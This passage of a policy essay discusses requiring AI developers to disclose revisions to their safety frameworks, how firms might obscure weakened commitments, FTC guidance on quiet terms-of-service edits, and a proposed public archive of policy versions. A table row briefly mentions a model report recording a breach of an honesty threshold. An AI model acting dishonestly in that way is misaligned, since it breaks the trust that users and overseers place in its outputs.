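Legal review could cost more because lawyers would hesitate to label a client's edits "weaker", and a company could face a fine for leaving out a borderline case. A regulator could reduce this cost by letting developers correct honest mistakes without a penalty.

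This duty should be easier to enforce than a general demand for a clear changelog. It depends mainly on judging which changes are material, and Zhu's language models agreed on that far more often than on what a developer had announced in its changelog.

A developer could also comply on paper while telling readers very little. It could:

- rewrite the whole framework, so that a redline marks almost every line;
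- hide three important changes among a hundred spelling corrections;
- combine several losses in one entry, such as "streamlined our governance section";
- describe every weaker commitment as "clarified"; or
- move a commitment to a document that the duty does not cover.

A standard form would prevent some of this. Each row could show one commitment's old and new wording side by side, a label from a fixed set for the direction of change, and the commitment's new location if the developer moved it. A regulator could then pick twenty commitments at random from the old version and check that the form accounted for each.

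Zhu points out that the EU's AI Office could calculate each company's silent revision rate now, because it already receives every signatory's updates and changelogs.

### Would more rules freeze bad standards?

Gallagher cites Dean Ball, who has said that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength. Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead.

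The current frameworks give some support to this view, because rules that locked them in would preserve many poor ones. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks against practices from established high-risk industries, and the best reached only 34%. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would still score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that the frameworks may work better for internal learning than for outside accountability.

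A developer required to list its changes could still drop a bad commitment whenever it liked, and it would get public credit for each commitment it strengthened. But every revision, including the good ones, would take a little more work. Some companies might respond by revising less often and combining their changes into one large rewrite, which is the hardest kind of revision to follow. Keeping the form short and exempting editorial corrections would limit this problem.

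Gallagher has the opposite worry, that disclosure alone is too weak. A developer can disclose every change to its framework even if the framework demands little of it. Gallagher points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors check companies against, so companies don't write their own. The SEC supervises the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

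That would address a problem that a list of changes cannot, but no such institution exists yet. Regulators could require a list much sooner, though its value would still depend on how specific the commitments were. Stelling and colleagues note that an explicit limit on acceptable risk makes a later weakening visible, but every developer scored below 25% on defining one.

### Quiet changes to terms of service

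Terms of service and privacy policies come under older consumer protection law. In February 2024, FTC staff warned about quiet, retroactive edits to these documents. An edit is retroactive if the company applies it to data it collected under the old terms.

Suppose a chatbot company promises in March not to train its models on users' conversations, then withdraws the promise in June. Training on conversations from March would break a promise that users may have relied on when they typed them, while training on conversations from July, after clear notice, would raise fewer legal problems. To show that the company broke its promise, the FTC would need to know when the company collected the data and what the policy said at the time, which a dated archive of old versions could provide.

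Anthropic emailed its users when it switched to opt-out training in 2025, so the change was not quiet in this sense. The warning also hardly applies to most safety frameworks, since few consumers choose a chatbot because of one.

The warning applied the long-standing federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which is still in force. Because the warning was staff guidance, it created no new legal duty.

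It is less certain whether the warning still guides enforcement. The FTC's leadership changed in 2025, and in July of that year the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to check whether they unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC does not seem to have brought a case against an AI developer over a quiet revision since the warning. Companies would be wise to treat the warning as a fair description of their legal risk, but users cannot count on the FTC to act.

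### What a common archive would need to hold

Under SB 53, developers publish frameworks on their own websites, whereas public companies file their annual reports in the SEC's archive. If a public company finds a mistake in its report, it files an amendment, and the original stays in the archive. A similar archive for AI policies would solve several problems that outsiders now work around.

| What the archive would hold | Problem it would address |
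|---|---|
| Every file a developer has published, with its hash | Meta replaced a framework without changing the version number |
| Separate dates for filing and taking effect | xAI edited a report but left its "last updated" date unchanged |
| The developer's reasons and list of changes | Changelogs leave out most material changes |
| Withdrawn versions | Anthropic's first three compliance frameworks are no longer on the site that hosted them |
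| Related policies, with links between them | Commitments move from one document to another |
| Reports on individual models | xAI's breach of its honesty threshold appeared in a model report |
| Regional versions of terms | Companies sometimes change the terms in only one country |

Zhu's collection is a small working model. Each document has an entry listing its developer, version, date, source and hash, and most have a plain-text copy that software can compare. If a developer replaces a file, Zhu adds the new one and keeps the old. A public errata file records corrections. But a researcher cannot make a company hand over a version it has withdrawn, and the documents remain under their owners' terms, which may restrict copying. A law could require developers to file their documents and allow the archive to republish them.

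None of the three regimes has such an archive yet. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports on safety incidents and on risks from the internal use of models, but not the frameworks. The EU's AI Office receives frameworks in confidence. New York's new office is probably the best candidate to keep an archive, because it can add publication requirements and must already publish a list of the large developers that register with it.

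The workload would be light at first because developers have each revised their frameworks only a few times, although usage policies and terms of service would add many more documents. The archive should also release an anonymised download log, like the SEC's, so that researchers can estimate how many readers fetch both the old and new versions of a policy.
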